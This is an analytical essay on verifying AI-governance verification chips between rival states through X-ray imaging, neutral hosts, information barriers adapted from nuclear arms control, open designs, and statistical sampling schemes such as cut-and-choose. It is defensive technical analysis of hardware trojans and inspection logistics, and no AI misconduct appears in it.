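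This leaves few neutral hosts for an inspection between the United States and China. Sweden, France and Germany belong to NATO, and Japan is also an American ally. Switzerland and Brazil are more plausible, and Switzerland has far more experience with chips. China might still object to Switzerland because the record 4 nm method had an American partner, according to USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*. The Swiss beamline is also a shared scientific facility, where a committee reviews proposals for beam time, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute. Regular inspections would therefore need a separate arrangement and probably a dedicated instrument.

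Hostile states have shared a synchrotron before. Iran and Israel both belong to SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, although its instruments are not designed to image chips at this resolution.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, favour neutral third-party authorities for checking chips. Baker and colleagues write that the inspected state may more readily believe that a third party has no wish to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, but that a new international body takes time to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries for some tasks.

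The main benefit of a neutral host is that neither rival has had years alone with the instrument. The host is still open to bribery, pressure and hacking, and its staff would see the design, so the inspection still needs the split data stream and the presence of both rivals.

Alternatively, each state can scan the same chip on its own instrument, which could be a laboratory one if the chip's wires are coarse enough. The two states have opposite reasons to cheat, so if both find that the chip matches the design, the result is convincing. If they disagree, they can examine the disputed spot together.

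Having both states scan the same chip doubles its radiation dose and the scanning time, and gives the state that scans first a chance to swap the chip before the second scan. Comparing wire roughness in the two images might reveal a swap, but only if both instruments have high enough resolution to show the roughness.

### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same conflict between checking an object and protecting its design. Sometimes a crude check is enough, because inspectors only need to know whether a container holds a large object. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did a similar job in Utah (*If you can't trust then verify*).

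Warheads are harder to inspect, because a measurement detailed enough to identify one can reveal how it works. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the warhead's radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". Many designs compare the warhead with a reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty.

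*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) states that a warhead authentication system has to accept genuine warheads, reject fakes and keep the design secret. Fear of leaks has prevented any practical use of such systems for more than fifty years. Even the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses.

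Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, trace the problem to the electronics inside the barrier. The host has to certify that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to authenticate it, or confirm that its results are true. Each needs close access to the device, which also gives them a chance to tamper with it. After about thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides.

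Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, because its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections that were not yet planned. Enthusiasts have already worked out the chip's complete circuit, so Kütt and Glaser hope to check the chip with high-resolution X-ray microscopy. The die measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm and was made with an 8-micrometre process. At the speed Batey and colleagues reached at Diamond Light Source, a two-dimensional image at 285 nm resolution would take about 17 hours.

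Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, avoid using processors. Their device has about 500 separate electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. One reason they give for avoiding processors is that X-rays cannot resolve the roughly 50 nm features in modern chips. That is no longer true for small areas, which flat scans have imaged at 18.9 nm, but it is still a fair description of what inspectors can do with a whole large die. They acknowledge that someone could substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave the certification procedure to future work.

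Chip inspectors can borrow a good deal from this. They too need randomly chosen samples, equipment that both sides can examine, and a way to stop either side from tampering with the equipment during the examination. Simple electronics help in both fields.

The information barrier works less well for chips than for warheads. A fake warhead differs from a real one in its bulk composition, so Kowitt and colleagues could tell enriched from depleted uranium using neutron counts from two short time windows. A trojan may change one via in a billion, which summary counts like these would not reveal. A barrier for chips would need a powerful computer to compare the whole image with a secret layout, and the inspectors would then have to trust that computer's chips.

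It would also raise too many false alarms to report only "pass" or "fail". Even at one error per million vias, somebody would have to check about 1,000 places on a large die, and each check would reveal a little of the design. A small chip might need only about five checks, which the inspected state might accept.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement for analysing other secret data that could work here. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so they could trust the machines. The inspected state could limit how much information got out by controlling an outer room, blocking cables and radio signals, and checking people as they left. It would still have to accept that the operators see whatever appears on their screens, with its own staff watching.

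### What an open design removes

A warhead's design has to stay secret, but a verification chip's design does not. This is the most useful difference between the two problems.

Commercial chips are closer to warheads in this respect. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers Can Now Reverse Engineer Entire Chips With X-Ray Technology* says that cheap X-ray imaging would help newcomers study established companies' chips and help governments look for backdoors in foreign ones. Backdoors are already a diplomatic issue. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A thorough check of such a chip would need Nvidia's layout file, which the company has good reason to protect. The file would probably reveal more to a rival than the scan would, because a rival that can buy the chip can already grind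 it down and photograph it.

If the states publish the complete design of a verification chip, imaging it cannot expose a secret circuit. Both sides hold the same layout before the factory starts work, so neither can later supply a false one. Outside experts can also look for flaws. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommends open designs for the part of an AI chip that attests to its software, so that a distrustful state can check that part for backdoors. It cites two existing projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Bellemare appeals to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy has its design. The secret is then each chip's key, and scanning one chip should reveal nothing about the keys in the others.

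A subtle weakness can go unnoticed even in a published design. *International Security Applications* cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. The paper proposes that rivals design the components jointly. They can then make one another justify every choice, and a choice with a hidden purpose is harder to defend.

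X-ray images would also expose the factory's methods, because they show how it forms wires and vias even if the circuit is public. This is less of a concern with older processes such as SKY130, whose rules are already public. Bellemare also lists open design kits for a 130 nm process at the German institute IHP and a 180 nm process at GlobalFoundries.

A supplier may insist on keeping one block of the circuit secret. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a buyer check properties of such a block before purchase, without seeing its design or relying on a trusted third party. This could help show that a secret design is sound, but an inspector would still need the layout to check that the factory had built that design.

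### Relying less on the scan

Papers on verifying AI agreements treat chip imaging as one safeguard among several, and none seems to explain how rival states would share an X-ray instrument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China in which inspectors initially have continuing physical access to AI chips. Both powers could also verify compliance independently. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

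Other proposals reduce the need for a chip that both sides trust. *International Security Applications* suggests passing everything through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little unless the other had a matching one. The states would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and its enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes controlling how information moves through the system to try to make mutually trusted chips unnecessary.

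Interviews and whistleblower protections could also expose an alteration that a falsified scan had hidden. A chip expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many employees. But a government that kept the work within a small, loyal group would be harder to catch.

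## Inspecting every chip or a sample

Each scan covers only one chip, even if both states trust the result, and inspectors should assume that a chip scanned at high resolution is no longer fit for use. Scanning every verification chip at that resolution would leave none to use, so inspectors have to scan a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. How reliable those conclusions are depends mainly on how many chips a cheat needs to alter.

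### The odds of picking an altered chip

If a fraction *f* of the chips carry an alteration and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, inspecting 300 gives a 3% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 inspections. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/*f* inspections, where *f* is the fraction of chips that are altered.

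This formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. For small batches it is easier to work with the share *p* of the batch that inspectors examine and the number *a* of altered chips in it. The chance of picking at least one is then roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵃ.

*TPAD* (2015), a proposal for chips that check themselves for trojans while they run, shows how much of a batch inspectors may have to destroy if each inspection destroys the chip. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 50 altered chips among 100,000, they have to destroy about 8% of the batch. With five altered chips among 10,000, the same proportion, they have to destroy 58%. (The formula gives slightly higher figures, 8.8% and 60%.) With a single altered chip, they have to destroy 99%.

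Inspections can also miss an alteration. If a scan recognises an altered chip only 80% of the time, the number of inspections needed at *f* = 1% rises from 299 to 373. But scanning more chips compensates only for random misses. If X-rays cannot show a change at all, as with most changes to dopants, inspectors will miss it in every chip they scan.

### How many altered chips a cheat needs

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing a random sample of one in every 1,000 finished devices, and imaging at least some of those in detail. If a cheat has compromised 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. For ten compromised devices the chance is 1%, and for one it is 0.1%.

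The paper distinguishes attacks by how many devices they need. Secretly training a large model takes many, breaking rules on the use or fine-tuning of an existing model may take only a few, and stealing a powerful model may take just one.

Sampling works well for large training runs if each AI chip has its own guarantee processor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. A cheater would then have to compromise about 4,000 guarantee processors, and a one-in-1,000 sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one compromised processor. If one guarantee processor serves a rack of 72 AI chips, the cheater has to compromise only 56, and the chance falls to about 5%.

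*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) states that sampling works only if a violation involves many altered items and the good ones do not vastly outnumber them. In its most demanding example, a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips out of 2.5 billion. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks about 25,000 seals a year and, by the paper's estimate, another 140,000 items.

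But those inspections, which check for signs of tampering, are much quicker than X-ray scans. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about one every two hours.

### Alterations in every chip and in a few

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. If someone alters the pattern, every chip printed from it will have the change, so in principle a thorough scan of one chip is enough to find it. *TPAD* similarly notes that malicious design software would probably affect all the chips made from the design. In practice, inspectors would scan several chips in case one scan missed the change.

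Random sampling is less reliable for small chips, because one mask can hold many copies of the pattern. Modern lithography machines can print an area of up to 26 by 33 mm at once, so a mask for a chip of 1 square millimetre may hold about 800 copies. If a cheat altered just one copy, one chip in 800 would be affected, and 299 random scans would have a 31% chance of including an altered chip. The inspectors could instead scan a chip from every position on the mask. It would be easier to compare the copies on the mask itself, where patterns are typically four times larger than on the chip. Mask makers already make such comparisons to find defects.

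A factory can also alter only part of a batch, for example by using a second set of masks for a few wafers. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that destructively inspecting a few chips is then not enough to clear the batch. The factory would not need to track the altered chips, because the trojan could act automatically wherever they ended up.

A sample taken at the factory gives no evidence about chips that someone swaps later. To catch those, inspectors have to draw further samples from chips in service.

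### Cut-and-choose

Cut-and-choose is a way to get trustworthy chips from a supplier the inspectors distrust. The name comes from sharing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses a piece, so the first child has a reason to cut fairly. Cryptographers use the same idea to check secret data by revealing a random part of it.

The supplier delivers more chips than the scheme needs. The inspectors choose at random which ones to scan, and the rest go into service. This suits X-ray inspection because the scan ruins only chips that nobody was going to use. The supplier must hand over every chip before the draw, and neither side may control the result. Each side can submit a sealed secret number, and the sum of the two numbers can determine the draw.

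Suppose a data centre needs one critical chip. The supplier delivers 20 and the inspectors scan 19. If the supplier has altered one, there is a 5% chance that it is the unscanned chip. If it has altered more than one, the inspectors will scan at least one of them. Reducing the 5% to 0.1% would take 999 scans for a single working chip, so inspectors need a better way to protect the most important devices.

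Installing several chips that check one another is much more effective. The paired guarantee processors in *International Security Applications* are one example, and cut-and-choose could extend the idea to five chips from one supplier. The inspectors would scan 15 of 20 chips and install the other five, and the device would lock unless all five agreed. To produce a false output, the supplier would have to alter exactly the five chips that the inspectors leave unscanned, and the chance of guessing them is

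1 / C(20, 5) = 1 / 15,504,

where C(20, 5) is the number of ways to choose five chips from 20. If the device followed the majority instead, three altered chips would be enough, and the supplier's chance would rise to about 0.9%.

Agreement between chips does not protect secrets, because one altered chip could still leak a key. Under the locking rule, it could also shut the device down.

### A chip designed for inspection

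States that commission a new verification chip can design it to make each scan far shorter. A suitable chip might be made with a "130 nm" process and have an area of 1 square millimetre and copper wires at a pitch of about 280 nm. Its published layout would include the metal fill, its read-only memory would store software as a pattern of vias, and its designers would exclude standard cells that look alike.

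Such a chip would have room for roughly 150,000 simple logic gates, which limits its uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for a guarantee processor that is fast enough for its checks and has a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. In some versions, the processor also encrypts the AI chip's data as it passes. Baker and colleagues put the data flow between AI servers at about 100 gigabytes per second, and between individual AI chips at terabytes per second. An encryption circuit that handles 16 bytes per clock cycle at 200 MHz, a reasonable speed for an old process, encrypts 3.2 gigabytes per second. Even the traffic between servers would need about 30 of these circuits.

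The small chip is therefore better suited to slower work, such as holding keys, signing reports or recording power use. Baker and colleagues think that devices for recording power use could be simple sensors. Analysing all of an AI chip's traffic would require a larger and faster processor, which would be much harder to inspect.

At the rate of NIST's laboratory instrument, as described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, two hours of data cover 250 square micrometres. One square millimetre contains 4,000 such areas, so scanning it takes

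4,000 × 2 h = 8,000 h,

or about 11 months. The test chip had only three layers of wires left, because the researchers had removed the upper ones. If a verification chip used only three wiring layers from the start, inspectors could scan the complete circuit without removing any of it, but the designers would probably need a larger die to fit the wires.

The Advanced Photon Source instrument described in *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* scans 400 square micrometres a minute at 50 nm. At that rate, one square millimetre takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, excluding the time needed to align the sample.

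Thinner silicon could make the synchrotron scan much faster. The chip in that experiment was 200 micrometres thick, and the instrument's tilt lengthened the X-rays' path through it to almost 600 micrometres. Silicon's penetration depth at 8 keV is about 70 micrometres, so only about 0.02% of the photons would get through. If inspectors thinned the chip to 20 micrometres, about 43% would get through, nearly 2,000 times as many. Thinning makes a chip fragile, but that matters little if the chip won't be used again.

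The instrument could not use all these extra photons, because its other parts would soon limit the scan speed. It can work with exposures of just under 0.02 seconds instead of 0.05, and its detector has a field of view of about 43 by 32 micrometres. At 1,200 exposures per area, scanning the whole chip would then take about five hours. Nobody has demonstrated a scan this fast, and it would also require automatic alignment.

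Coarser wires also shorten the scan, even though they make the die larger. Doubling every dimension of a circuit quadruples its area but cuts the exposure needed per unit of area by a factor of 16. The complete scan therefore takes a quarter as long, provided that the supply of photons limits its speed.

The gain is greater for the laboratory instrument because a larger X-ray source also emits more photons. Its scan time per unit of area falls by a factor of about 64, and its time for the complete circuit falls by a factor of 16, from 8,000 hours to about 500. At that rate, 19 laboratory instruments could scan 299 chips in a year. Moving the stage between exposures would add to the scan time, and the wider wires would make the chip slower.

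### How many instruments a fleet would need

The number of verification chips depends on where they sit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for one guarantee processor per AI chip or one for several AI chips in the same enclosure. Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring could require a device for every AI chip, or millions in total, but that one per server rack would be enough if states accept larger errors.

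*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses a round figure of 10 million AI chips worldwide, which sales since 2023 have probably exceeded. The table starts from that figure and shows how many synchrotron instruments would be needed to scan the chips within a year if each instrument had 5,000 hours of beam time. Each verification chip has an area of 1 square millimetre.

| Chips to scan | Number | Instruments, at 42 hours per chip | Instruments, at 5 hours per chip |
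|---|---|---|---|
| One for each AI chip | 10 million | 83,000 | 10,000 |
| One per server of 8 AI chips | 1.25 million | 10,400 | 1,250 |
| One per rack of 72 AI chips | 139,000 | 1,160 | 140 |
| A random 1 in 1,000 of 10 million | 10,000 | 83 | 10 |
| Sample to catch a cheat who altered 4,000 of 10 million, with 95% probability | 7,400 | 62 | 7 |
| Sample to catch a cheat who altered 1%, with 95% probability | 299 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

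At the measured rate, a laboratory instrument running 8,000 hours a year would scan one chip a year, so scanning all the chips within a year would take one instrument per chip. The world's 50 or so synchrotrons could not scan every chip, even in the scheme with one per rack, but the sample of 299 would need only a few synchrotron instruments at the measured rate.

Using one verification chip per rack instead of one per AI chip cuts the number of scans needed for full inspection by a factor of 72, but hardly changes the number needed for sampling. With one per rack, a cheat who needs 4,000 AI chips alters 56 of the 139,000 verification chips, the same proportion as before, so the inspectors still have to scan more than 7,000.

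Full inspection is most valuable where one altered chip could do serious harm. If one is enough to steal a powerful model, an affordable sample is unlikely to include it, and the theft can't be undone. But full inspection has to leave the chips working, which rules out fine X-ray scans of ordinary chips.

The laser imaging that Krachenfels and colleagues tested is a more realistic way to check every chip. Their fastest setting would take about nine hours per square millimetre. At that speed, about 160 instruments could check 139,000 chips in a year without a synchrotron, but they could miss changes made only in the metal. *SCARF* (2024) also treats destructive inspection as suitable only for random samples, and lists power measurements and logic tests as ways to check chips before they reach the market.

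The best argument for sampling is that a cheater has to act before knowing which chips the inspectors will pick. One confirmed alteration can discredit the whole batch and show that the supplier broke the agreement, so a state that values the agreement may be unwilling to take even a modest risk of detection. Sampling also lets inspectors examine each chosen chip far more thoroughly than they could if they had to inspect every chip.

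### A mixed scheme

States can combine quick checks of every chip with slow checks of a few. Suppose an agreement needs 10,000 small verification chips, which would allow ten for each of 1,000 large data centres. A 200 mm wafer holds roughly 25,000 dies of 1 square millimetre, so spare chips would cost little compared with scanning them. The factory could deliver 10,320 chips, and the inspection could go as follows:

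1. Both sides test every chip electrically, record its unique physical fingerprint and image it with a laser. They also take an X-ray scan at a resolution of about 1 micrometre, which could reveal an extra or obviously different die at a much lower dose than a fine scan. The laser imaging would keep 12 instruments busy for a year.
2. They draw 320 chips at random.
3. They scan 299 of these at 50 nm, which takes two and a half years on one synchrotron instrument at the measured rate, or about four months if the faster scan of thinned chips works.
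4. They grind down the other 21 and examine them with electron microscopes, including for changes to the dopants. That is enough to find such a change if it affects every chip.
5. The remaining 10,000 go into service at randomly assigned locations.

The electrical and laser measurements have to be recorded before the scan, because the scan probably ruins the chip. If the scan then finds nothing wrong, those measurements show how an unaltered chip behaves and can serve as the reference for the rest of the batch. They replace the damaged chip as the reference, much like the authenticated reference warhead that *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) calls a "golden copy".

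The 299 fine scans would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if there were 100, but only a 25% chance if there were ten and a 3% chance if there were one. If there is a 50% chance that the quick checks can detect the kind of change the cheat has made, the overall chance of discovery with ten altered chips rises to about 63%. If the quick checks can't detect the change in one chip, they will probably miss it in all ten, so treating the ten checks as independent would overstate the chance of discovery, putting it at more than 99.9%.

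Inspectors could also scan random regions of more chips instead of scanning 299 completely. If the change occupies one spot, scanning a fifth of each of about 1,500 chips takes the same beam time and gives the same chance of finding it, but ruins five times as many chips. Scanning regions works better for changes that are spread out. If an added circuit touches ten widely separated places, scanning a random fifth of the die in scattered patches has an 89% chance of covering at least one of them. If every chip has the change, inspectors could divide the die into five parts and scan a different part on each of five chips.

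False alarms would be manageable. If each chip has a million vias and the software misjudges one in a million, 299 scans would produce about 300 false differences. Comparing the scans would help separate these from real differences, since a random error is unlikely to appear at the same place in two chips.

*International Security Applications* proposes two more checks: giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack, and rewarding official teams, including intelligence agencies, if they can compromise the production process. These trials would show whether the sampling works in practice, which cannot be determined from the formulas alone.

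The inspectors would also have to keep sampling after the chips go into service. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends random inspections at short notice, in which inspectors choose chips by serial number. The inspected state would send those chips for scanning and replace them with spares from the original batch.

If inspectors sample 300 of the 10,000 chips each year, and ten have been swapped for altered ones, they have a 26% chance of catching at least one in the first year and a 78% chance over five years. A single swapped chip has an 86% chance of going unnoticed for all five years. Where one chip could do serious damage, the states would do better to install several chips whose outputs must match, and to store no valuable secrets on any of them.
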